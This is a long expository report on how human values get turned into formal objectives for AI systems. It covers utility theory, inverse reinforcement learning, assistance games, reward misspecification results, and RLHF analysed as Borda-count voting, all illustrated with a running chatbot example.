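# Specifying values for AI governance with simplified models of people

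## How values become a formal objective, and what is simplified on the way

Value specification is the task of stating what an AI system should aim at or respect, in a form that people can train on, test or enforce. A score for every answer that a chatbot might give qualifies, as does a legal clause that a court can apply, but "be helpful" does not. Legislators, companies and engineers all take part in this task by producing governance frameworks. A governance framework is a law, a developer's published rules or a training procedure that settles what a system should aim at and who decides it. Training procedures count because they settle these questions even if nobody has written the answers down.

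Each framework relies on an agent model, a formal or legal description of what the people served by the system want and how they choose. Real people are more complicated than any such description. For example, a user tells a chatbot that she is about to quit her job and put her savings into a café, and she asks for advice. She wants reassurance tonight, but on reflection, perhaps a month from now, she would want to have heard that the rent in her plan is too high. The chatbot's developer has to decide whether a warm answer or a frank one counts as better.

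The developer could leave that to users, which requires elicitation, a procedure for collecting people's values or preferences. The result can depend heavily on the procedure. A user might press a thumbs-up button for the warm answer tonight but favour the frank one when surveyed a month later. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for combining her preference with everyone else's. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users slightly prefer the warm answer, while the other 400, whose savings are at stake, much prefer the frank one. A majority vote would select the warm answer, but a rule that accounts for how much people care might select the frank one.

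### From preferences to numbers

The technical notion of a preference is narrower than the everyday one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which a particular agent ranks one item against another. The basic relation is "at least as good as", written X ≽ Y. A person strictly prefers X to Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. She is indifferent between them if both hold.

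Two properties turn a heap of comparisons into an ordering. Completeness means that for any two options X ≽ Y holds, or Y ≽ X, or both, so that she never draws a blank. Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Given both properties and a finite list of options, it is always possible to assign each option a number u such that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. That assignment is a utility function. With infinitely many options the two properties may not suffice. Someone who cares first about accuracy, and looks at warmth only to break exact ties, has a complete and transitive ordering, yet if accuracy and warmth vary continuously, no single number can represent it. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a further condition, continuity, closes the gap. (Roughly, a tiny change in an option must never cause a jump in its rank.)

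Such a function may carry only ordinal information, meaning how the options rank. If the café user, on reflection, ranks the frank answer above the warm one and the warm one above a refusal to comment, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Cardinal information adds the size of the gaps. The standard way to get it is to ask about gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose the refusal is assigned 0 and the frank answer 1. If she is indifferent between the warm answer for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of the frank answer and a 25% chance of the refusal, the warm answer gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. The method works only if her choices among gambles meet further consistency conditions.

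Even then, the end points of each person's scale are a convention, so two people's numbers share no unit. If one user puts the frank answer at 1 and the warm one at 0, and another does the reverse, the two answers tie when the scores are added. If the second user's scale is changed to run from 0 to 10, the warm answer wins by 10 to 1, even though the new scale preserves everything her gambles revealed about her. A click on one of two answers provides even less information, because it is a single ordinal comparison that shows which answer the user preferred but not by how much.

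### Omissions and falsehoods

A formal model of the café user can differ from the real woman in two ways. An abstraction leaves something out, such as her mother's opinion of cafés. An idealisation makes the model usable by assuming something the modeller knows is false, as when physicists assume a surface has no friction. The modeller can add an omitted detail later without contradicting the model, but correcting an idealisation means withdrawing the false assumption.

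Abstraction and idealisation are hard to separate in practice. The philosopher Charles Mills objected to ideal theory in political philosophy because it idealises, but he accepted abstraction. *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2017) replies that either the distinction exists only relative to a modeller's purposes, or every model in political theory contains idealisations. AI training shows how the distinction can depend on purpose. A record of what the café user clicked tonight has no time dimension, which looks like a simple omission. When a developer uses the record to train a chatbot that the user will consult for years, leaving out time has the same effect as assuming that she never changes her mind.

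### Five assumptions

Most formal treatments of what people want rest on some selection from five assumptions. Each of them buys the developer or the legislator something.

| Assumption | What it claims about people | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Their preferences are complete and consistent | One utility function can stand for each person |
| Stability | Their preferences do not shift | Answers collected once stay valid |
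| Revelation | Their choices show their preferences | Clicks and ratings count as evidence of what they want |
| Comparability | It is possible to weigh preferences across people | A sum or an average has a meaning |
| Authority | Satisfying their preferences is the right aim | A higher score means a better system |

This report assesses all eight cases that follow, from reward learning to European law and public deliberation, against these five assumptions. Each assumption is false of some people in ordinary life, and the cases differ in which assumptions they need and in what happens when one is false.

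Coherence can fail because there is no preference to find. Asked whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, a person may be unable to answer, and more thinking need not help. An interface that forces her to choose will still record a preference. Consistency can also fail. If each of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them. By transitivity she should also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she isn't. People can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different feature stands out in each comparison. With chatbot answers, this could happen if A is visibly warmer than B, B visibly more accurate than C, and C visibly shorter than A, while the other differences are too small to notice.

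The classic reply is that circular preferences are irrational. A stamp collector who has them will pay ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and another ten to get A back, and a dealer can repeat this forever. The argument assumes she will always pay for the next swap, however much she has already lost, but many people would stop after the first round. At best, it gives her a reason to make her preferences consistent, but it isn't evidence that she has done so.

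Preferences are not always stable over time. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The standard economic model cannot accommodate both preferences. It divides the value of a good by (1 + r)^t, where r is a fixed discount rate and t is the delay in days, so one apple today is worth more than two tomorrow only if 1 > 2/(1 + r). Dividing both sides by (1 + r)^50 shows that one apple on day 50 must then be worth more than two on day 51. Someone with the common preferences plans to wait for two apples but, when day 50 comes, probably takes the one. The café user has a similar problem, because the wish for reassurance is strongest when the answer is about to arrive.

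Chatbots help form the wishes that developers then measure. This is the central point of *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which describes people as having layers of preferences, over short and long horizons, and building some of them during the interaction itself. If the café user comes back every evening for encouragement, her taste for it may grow, and a developer who measures only satisfaction cannot tell whether the system respects her or has trained her to like what it offers. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fixed preferences, combined with changing prices and information, can account for fashions, habits and even addiction. That seems hard to accept for someone whose tastes have changed since childhood, and it fits badly with the influence chatbots have on what their users want.

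A person's choices can reflect manners and circumstances as well as preferences. A dinner guest who can choose between the last apple in the bowl and nothing politely takes nothing. If an orange is added to the bowl, she takes the apple, because doing so no longer seems rude. Her liking for apples has not changed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house when offered tea, but leaves in a hurry when offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both people are behaving sensibly, yet they break a standard rule for inferring preferences from choices, which is that adding or removing an option that nobody picks should not affect the choice among the rest. Likewise, the café user may click on the warm answer because the other one was rude, or because it was late and she wanted to stop. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem as bundling,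 in which a preference mixes a person's values with other signals and the data do not label which is which.

The difficulty with comparability is that what people say doesn't reliably show whose preference is stronger. Suppose some friends are planning a holiday. One says that another week in the mountains would kill him, and another says mildly that she would rather not go to the beach. He may suffer more than she does, or he may just talk that way. A majority vote avoids the comparison by giving every wish the same weight. Cost-benefit analysis converts the wishes into money, which gives more weight to people who have more of it. Some choice about how to weight the wishes is unavoidable, and the friends' own rankings don't determine which choice is right.

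Philosophers most often attack the assumption of authority. People sometimes want things because they have the facts wrong or wish somebody ill, and many smokers would prefer not to want cigarettes. The usual remedy is to filter, or "launder", preferences before counting them, for instance by counting only what a person would want if she were calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors. It is hard to find out what a person would want under those conditions, and if other people do the filtering, they need to answer the charge of paternalism. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that every such repair brings in a standard from outside the preferences. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should not align AI to aggregated human preferences at all, because even coherent and locally legitimate ones frequently drive societies towards dysfunction.

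The assumption slips in easily partly because the theory of rational choice both describes how people choose and advises them on how they should. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* contrasts this with chemistry, which describes molecules but doesn't advise them. The economist Amartya Sen's work also brought out a tension between the idea that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off and the idea that their choices reveal those preferences. People choose partly out of concern for others, for justice or for tradition. If "preference" covers everything that moves a person to choose, satisfying her preferences need not make her better off. But if it covers only her own welfare, her choices no longer reliably reveal her preferences.

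### The case for simplifying

Developers and lawmakers can know all this and still have good reasons to simplify. The most practical is that training adjusts a model's parameters to raise a score, so developers must first supply a score that a computer can calculate repeatedly for any output. Often that score comes from a reward model, a learned function that scores a system's outputs. People can compare two short answers in a minute, while an interview about what they value in life takes an afternoon, so with a fixed budget developers can collect shallow information from many people or deep information from a few. They can then turn the comparisons into graded scores by assuming noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This adds only one parameter, for how error-prone people are. Even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan,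 Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticises preference-based alignment on philosophical grounds, calls the central assumption of rational choice theory "wildly successful" and grants that its noisy version is useful in practice. More realism can even make people's wishes harder to infer, because a model flexible enough to allow for every human quirk may fit the same behaviour with quite different wishes.

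Exact assumptions also make proofs possible, including proofs that something cannot be done. In 1986, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause studied a person who ranks options separately on several aspects, as the café user might rank answers on warmth and on accuracy. They showed that no rule for merging these rankings can satisfy four plausible conditions and still produce a complete and transitive overall ranking. A novelist could describe the woman's inner conflict far better, but a developer would not learn from the novel to stop looking for a perfect merging rule.

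If a company publishes its users' comparisons and its averaging rule, a regulator can check the result by recomputing it, which is not possible if the company reports only that its staff weighed the users' deeper interests. A public rule, even a crude one, also limits what the company can quietly do in its own favour.

Simple models also protect participants from one another. A click from someone who writes badly counts as much as a click from a professor. Once organisers start to weigh reasons, articulate people gain an advantage, and somebody has to judge whose reasons are good. Giving people authority has its problems, but it similarly protects them from being overruled by the developer. The café user is an adult spending her own money. If she asks for encouragement, it is far from obvious that a company on another continent should decide that she needs advice about rent.

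This is a strong case, and critics of formal models tend to overlook how much of it their own proposals would have to give up. Its weakness is that an idealisation that is harmless in a description can do harm when it becomes a training target. The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have argued that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box, but they tie the argument to the economists' specific purposes. Somebody who forecasts coffee sales can ignore why people drink coffee, and a forecast that is slightly off does little damage. But when somebody trains a system to raise a score, training pushes the system towards whatever raises it, even where a higher score doesn't serve the interests it is meant to represent.

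### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers closely to try to find out how far researchers rely on these assumptions. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each, all on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback. They gathered 576 of the papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, sorted them by citation count and dropped the ones that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators from the team scored each remaining paper on a rubric of 13 questions, each with two possible answers and a "not applicable" option. The main results appear below with two measures of how well the annotators agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

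| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Names no group whose values count | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

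A "thin" description treats values as purely instrumental and calculative, while a "thick" one places them in a social context. Only 3% of the papers gave a thick description.

The most reliable result in the table is that preferences stand in for values. The figure for static values is close to worthless, because the two annotators agreed about as often as they would have by tossing coins, and the split between thin and thick is not much more reliable. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their rates for individual questions average about 70%. Their figures on human raters are also hard to reconcile. They count 29 papers that state how many people rated outputs, but say that 77% of the papers with human raters give no number. Together, these figures imply about 126 papers with human raters in a sample of 94.

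The sampling matters more, because all four starting papers belong to the tradition of learning from human preferences, and a collection of well-cited papers that cite them will lean heavily towards that tradition. Work that approaches values through law or moral philosophy was less likely to be included. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, because maximising a score is built into the method. A different review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), screened its papers for a concern with moral and social values, which it defined as factors that lead to preferences or otherwise help to coordinate group decisions. Under that definition, preferences result from values, so a researcher who collects preferences has evidence about values but still has to infer the values themselves.

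A missing definition also doesn't prove that nobody thought about the matter. Smart and colleagues quote Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman research system well enough to avoid catastrophe. In one of the four starting papers, Long Ouyang and colleagues stated that their method fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Both teams knew what they were setting aside, so their simplifications are idealisations in the strict sense. Other teams in the sample may have overlooked the question, and the 79% figure does not distinguish between the two kinds.

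## Inferring what people want from their behaviour

A developer who can't write down what people want could instead build a machine that works it out by watching them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed this in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system might take, and the system searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. If someone fills a coffee pot every morning, a system using this method should infer that she wants coffee.

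*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) criticises the simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function from her behaviour and adopts it as its own. A robot that learned this way from someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, which makes her a poor teacher. She would do better to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise, even if its first few cups are undrinkable.

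### Assistance games

Their alternative, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. The starting state of the world is random, and so is a parameter θ that determines the human's reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know in advance how likely each value is. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot can earn a high reward only by serving an objective that it has to learn from the human's actions.

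In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act this way can conclude from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It would plan for the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

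Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed choices are worth 51 in total. Mixing is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone acting alone would mix only at 0.5. The human now chooses partly to show the robot what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the same basic set-up, in which only the human knows the objective and both players share a starting belief, and lets the human's strategy depend on the robot's current belief about her.

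Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best pair of strategies as if somebody could coordinate the two players by programming both, but they accept that nobody can program a human.

The game needs four of the five assumptions. It gives the human one consistent objective (coherence) that never changes (stability), treats her actions as evidence of it (revelation) and makes serving it the robot's only aim (authority). Because θ is fixed, the game also excludes the possibility that the robot changes what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that the idea of a single known objective is still in use a decade later. The remaining assumption, comparability, is needed as soon as the robot serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that maximises the sum of several people's rewards, which gives each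 of them a reason to mislead it. They explored a partial remedy in which people must live with the choices they use as demonstrations, so they lose something by pretending.

### Noisy rationality

To learn anything from behaviour, the robot needs a formula that links rewards to actions. The most popular is noisy rationality, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write in this form:

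P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes both the reward a person gets at once and the reward she can expect later. The constant β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. For a choice between two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, described in the next section.

Suppose the chatbot's developer considers two hypotheses, that the café user values a warm answer at 2 and a frank one at 1, or the reverse, and gives each a 50% chance. With β = 1, a person who prefers warmth clicks on the warm answer with probability e²/(e² + e) = 0.73, and a person who prefers frankness does so with probability 0.27. One warm click raises the probability of the warmth hypothesis to 73%. Each further warm click multiplies the odds by e, so three in a row bring them to about 20 to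 1, or 95%. With β = 3, a single click would have the same effect as those three. For any positive β, the developer ends up favouring the hypothesis that matches the answer with more clicks, and β affects only how quickly the developer becomes confident.

Now suppose that on reflection she prefers frankness, but she uses the chatbot late in the evening and clicks on the warm answer 70 times out of 100. With β = 1, the surplus of 40 clicks gives odds of e⁴⁰, more than 10¹⁷ to 1, in favour of the wrong hypothesis, that she prefers warmth. Collecting more clicks would average out random slips but add to the error from a consistent bias like this one.

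### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both what a person wants and the errors she makes. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour, π, and every pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains it perfectly. More data would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

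They then construct some absurd explanations that fit. Perhaps the café user wants nothing, and her planner produces the same clicks whatever her reward function is. Or she wants to do exactly what she does, so each action she takes earns one point, every other action earns none, and she always picks the action that earns the most immediately. Or each action she takes loses her a point, and she always picks the worst one available. Both parts of the correct explanation can also be reversed, so that she hates everything she really loves and plans to get as little of what she wants as possible, and a system that accepted this explanation would confidently work against her.

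When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that program. The explanation "She wants to do exactly what she does" needs only the program for her behaviour, a rule that awards a point for following it and a search for the highest score. Reversing the correct explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish the reversed version from the correct one.

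The correct explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how far she falls short in each situation. Psychologists have found, for instance, that showing people an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is longer, and their whole argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. But if the conjecture is false, the correct explanation is only as short as the absurd ones, so its length is still no reason to choose it.

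People infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which behaviour reflects a want and which is a slip. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them. Asking the café user what she wants doesn't remove the need for them. Her answer is more behaviour, and it is informative only if she is sincere and knows what she wants, so somebody still has to decide whether her evening clicks are a preference or a lapse.

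### The short-sighted walker

Once that decision is made, people's errors can help an observer infer what they want. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, because with real people they would have needed to know the true rewards in advance. One of their simulated worlds is a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two cells that each give a reward of between 0 and 4 points. A walker who plans far ahead makes a detour round a hole to reach a distant cell worth 4 points, whether the nearer cell gives 1 point or none, so her route reveals nothing about the nearer cell. A walker who plans only five steps ahead heads for the nearer cell if it gives any reward, so an observer who knows how short-sighted she is can learn something about that reward from her route.

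They found a similar effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward settings. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the inference typically gave the correct setting a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned three steps ahead, it gave about 50%, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would leave the road to overtake.

The benefit disappears if the observer mistakes a short-sighted walker for a noisily rational one. A simplified calculation that ignores the ice and the distances shows why. Suppose the near and far cells each have a reward of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all 25 combinations equally likely, at 4% each. The true rewards are 1 in the near cell and 4 in the far cell, but the walker can see only the near cell and goes there. With those rewards, a noisily rational walker with β = 1 would choose the near cell with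 probability e/(e + e⁴), or about 5%, compared with an average of 50% over all combinations. The observer therefore cuts the probability of the true combination from 4% to 0.4%, and would have done better to ignore the walk. An observer who knows that the walker sees only the near cell, and wouldn't go there for nothing, correctly rules out the five combinations in which its reward is 0. This raises the probability of the true combination, though only to 5%.

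In the full simulations, too, wrongly assuming noisy rationality could be worse than making no inference, and it did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Observers who assumed the right kind of error but misjudged its degree still did better in many cases than those who assumed noisy rationality.

### How wrong the model can be

Nobody will have a perfect model of people, so it matters how quickly the inference deteriorates as the model gets worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that if people are noisily rational but the model has the wrong β, the inferred reward function still ranks every course of action correctly, given unlimited data. If only the best course of action matters, people's behaviour can depart from the formula in any way, as long as the best action is still the one they choose most often in each situation. The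 café user, with her 70 warm clicks, does not meet this condition.

This tolerance does not extend to mistakes in the discount factor γ, which is the previous section's 1/(1 + r), applied once for each step of delay. Nor does it extend to mistakes in the model of how actions lead to results, such as how slippery the ice is. The 2023 theorem required the rankings to match exactly, which left open whether a small mistake would do only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical rankings. They showed that with any mistake in γ, however small, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

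The cause is a type of bonus that doesn't change behaviour. Each place s has a score Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Along any route, each step cancels what the previous step added, so only the score of the starting point remains. A person with γ = 0.98 therefore behaves identically with and without the bonus. If the learner assumes 0.99, the bonus no longer cancels, and each step leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′). With scores in the thousands, the remainder is much larger than ordinary rewards of around 1. Under the learner's assumption, the two reward functions lead to quite different behaviour, but the data are the same for both, so any reward function it infers will be far from at least one of them.

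Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a worst case. For any data set with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The trick is to put all of her oddity into tiny intervals around the actions that the learner happens to observe. They consider such a person unlikely, and prove a more hopeful result under two conditions:

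expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which the constant c measures. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a 3 × 3 grid that violates this condition, where going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

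| Mismatch between the model and the person | Consequence for the inferred reward | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Every course of action still ranks correctly | Skalse and Abate, 2023 |
| Any errors that leave the best action the most frequent | The best course of action is still correct | Skalse and Abate, 2023 |
| Slightly wrong γ, or slightly wrong model of how actions lead to results | A large error is possible | Skalse and Abate, 2024 |
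| Small oddities placed around the observed actions | A large error is possible | Hong and colleagues |
| Small differences, under the two conditions above | Average error grows at most linearly | Hong and colleagues |

The last row is consistent with the third. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function a person might have, so one bad case defeats it. Hong and colleagues bound an average, and they exclude the invisible bonuses by assuming that one reward function fits best. The two teams also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the parameters of the reward functions, but Skalse and Abate object that a small difference in parameters can hide a complete reversal. For example, a reward function multiplied by 0.001 is numerically very close to the same function multiplied by −0.001, yet the two rank everything in opposite order.

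Linear growth can also be steep. Hong and colleagues give a formula for an upper limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor γ can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and a γ of 0.98 instead of 0.99, the limit is 400. At that divergence, the model would typically underestimate the probability of the person's actual choices by a factor of e⁴⁰⁰, so the limit guarantees almost nothing here.

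Their experiments are more encouraging than their formula. Ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The team trained a program to imitate the players' pooled play, then blended it in varying proportions with a near-perfect pilot to get more and less accurate models of the players. The more a model relied on the imitation, the more accurately it located the pad. But the only unknown was a single number, the pad's horizontal position. What a person wants from a chatbot has many more dimensions, and more than one answer is much more likely to fit.

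### Three attempts at correction

The simplest correction is to fit β to the data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that an intermediate value worked best. If the robot's model treats behaviour as random, the robot learns nothing, and if it treats behaviour as perfect, the robot can't distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same route. For the café user's 100 clicks, the best fit under the warmth hypothesis is β = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. With this value, the odds fall from e⁴⁰ to e³⁴ but still favour the wrong hypothesis.

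Another option is to combine behaviour with other kinds of feedback, as Skalse and Abate suggest. This can help if the sources have different weaknesses. For example, the developer might ask the café user each morning which answer she is glad to have received. But one morning answer in favour of frankness, even with β = 5, moves the odds by only e⁵, so the evening clicks would still outweigh it by a factor of e²⁹. To change the outcome, the developer has to collect many more morning answers or decide, on grounds other than the clicks, to give evening clicks less weight.

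Modelling the systematic error directly has the best experimental support, from the simulated walkers and the ten pilots. Learning the error from data is harder. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. All of these experiments date from 2022 or earlier and used grids, simulated cars and a video game, where the experimenters could say what counted as a mistake. A chatbot developer can't. If the model treats the café user as short-sighted in the evening, the chatbot will give frank answers to someone who chose warm ones 70 times out of 100. She may be grateful a month later, or she may simply have liked the warm answers, and her clicks fit both explanations equally well.

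## Training one reward model on many people's comparisons

The café user's clicks were hard to interpret even though they all came from one person. Chatbot developers usually pool comparisons from many people and train on them with a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers tend to treat RLHF as a way to estimate what people want. It is also a way to make a collective decision, because people disagree and the chatbot still ends up with a single pattern of behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that analyses RLHF using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

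### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF starts with a language model that already gives sensible answers. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and pick the one they prefer. Longer rankings, such as those OpenAI collected from the public in 2025, can be split into pairs. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

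The reward model usually takes the Bradley–Terry form, which is noisy rationality applied to two options:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Here r(y) is the reward for response y. Equal rewards mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means a 95% chance. To fit the rewards, the developer minimises this quantity:

loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner)))

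A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore pushes the rewards to agree with the clicks.

Neither formula records who made the choice, and a single reward function represents all annotators. If most people pick the warm answer and one picks the frank one, her choice is modeled as random error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices. This approach is statistically sound if annotators agree apart from random errors. Otherwise, fitting the model settles their disagreement by an 18th-century voting rule.

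### An election by Borda count

The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda. For chatbots, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response chosen at random. Under ideal conditions, Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace parts of this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

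The proof is short. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, draws all rivals from the same pool and lets every response have any reward at all. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Written out, that condition is:

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response (a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie on both sides), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

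Suppose that 51 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so its Borda score is 0.51. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it scores (0.49 + 1)/2 = 0.745. C scores (0.49 + 0)/2 = 0.245. B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The fitted rewards are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C, so the reward model predicts that B would beat A 67% of the time, but only 49% of the annotators prefer B to A.

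B is arguably the better choice, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability, and they report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over ones that people either love or hate. The role of C is harder to defend. Nobody ranks A between B and C, so C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. If the developer deletes C, A wins by 51 to 49, so the presence of a misspelled copy would decide how the chatbot behaves.

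Training then widens the gap. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot produces each response with probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(k × reward)

where a larger k means a weaker penalty for drifting. If the original model produced A, B and C equally often, B's share rises to 58% with k = 1 and to 97% with k = 5.

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, assuming the rest is noise. This can reverse the result because it replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins.

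Annotators may also disagree for reasons missing from the data. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who restated the Borda result for RLHF, call this hidden context. One annotator may pick the frank answer because she once lost money on a café, while another picks the warm one because she is judging tone. The context can also vary within one person. A café user may want warmth at night and frankness in the morning. If the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response, it can't tie a preference to the person or mood behind it, so it merges all the preferences by Borda score, in whatever proportions they occurred among the annotators. Siththaranjan and his colleagues proposed learning a spread of possible scores for each response, so that a response that divides people looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre. This shows the disagreement,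 but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a new response raises utility by 1 for 80% of people and lowers it by 6 for the other 20%. Annotators from the large group pick it over the old response with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and annotators from the small group with probability σ(−6) = 0.002. It therefore wins 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.002, or about 58.5%, of comparisons, but it changes average utility by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4.

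In another population, everyone gains about 0.345 from the new response, so it also wins about 58.5% of comparisons, which is σ(0.345). The developer sees the same data in both cases and can't distinguish them by adding more annotators if each annotator makes only one choice. Yet the developer should reject the response in the first population and adopt it in the second.

This happens because σ is S-shaped. Once a person is almost certain to reject a response, disliking it more hardly changes her clicks. If the 20% lost 60 instead of 6, the win rate would still be about 58.5%. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem disappears only if the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

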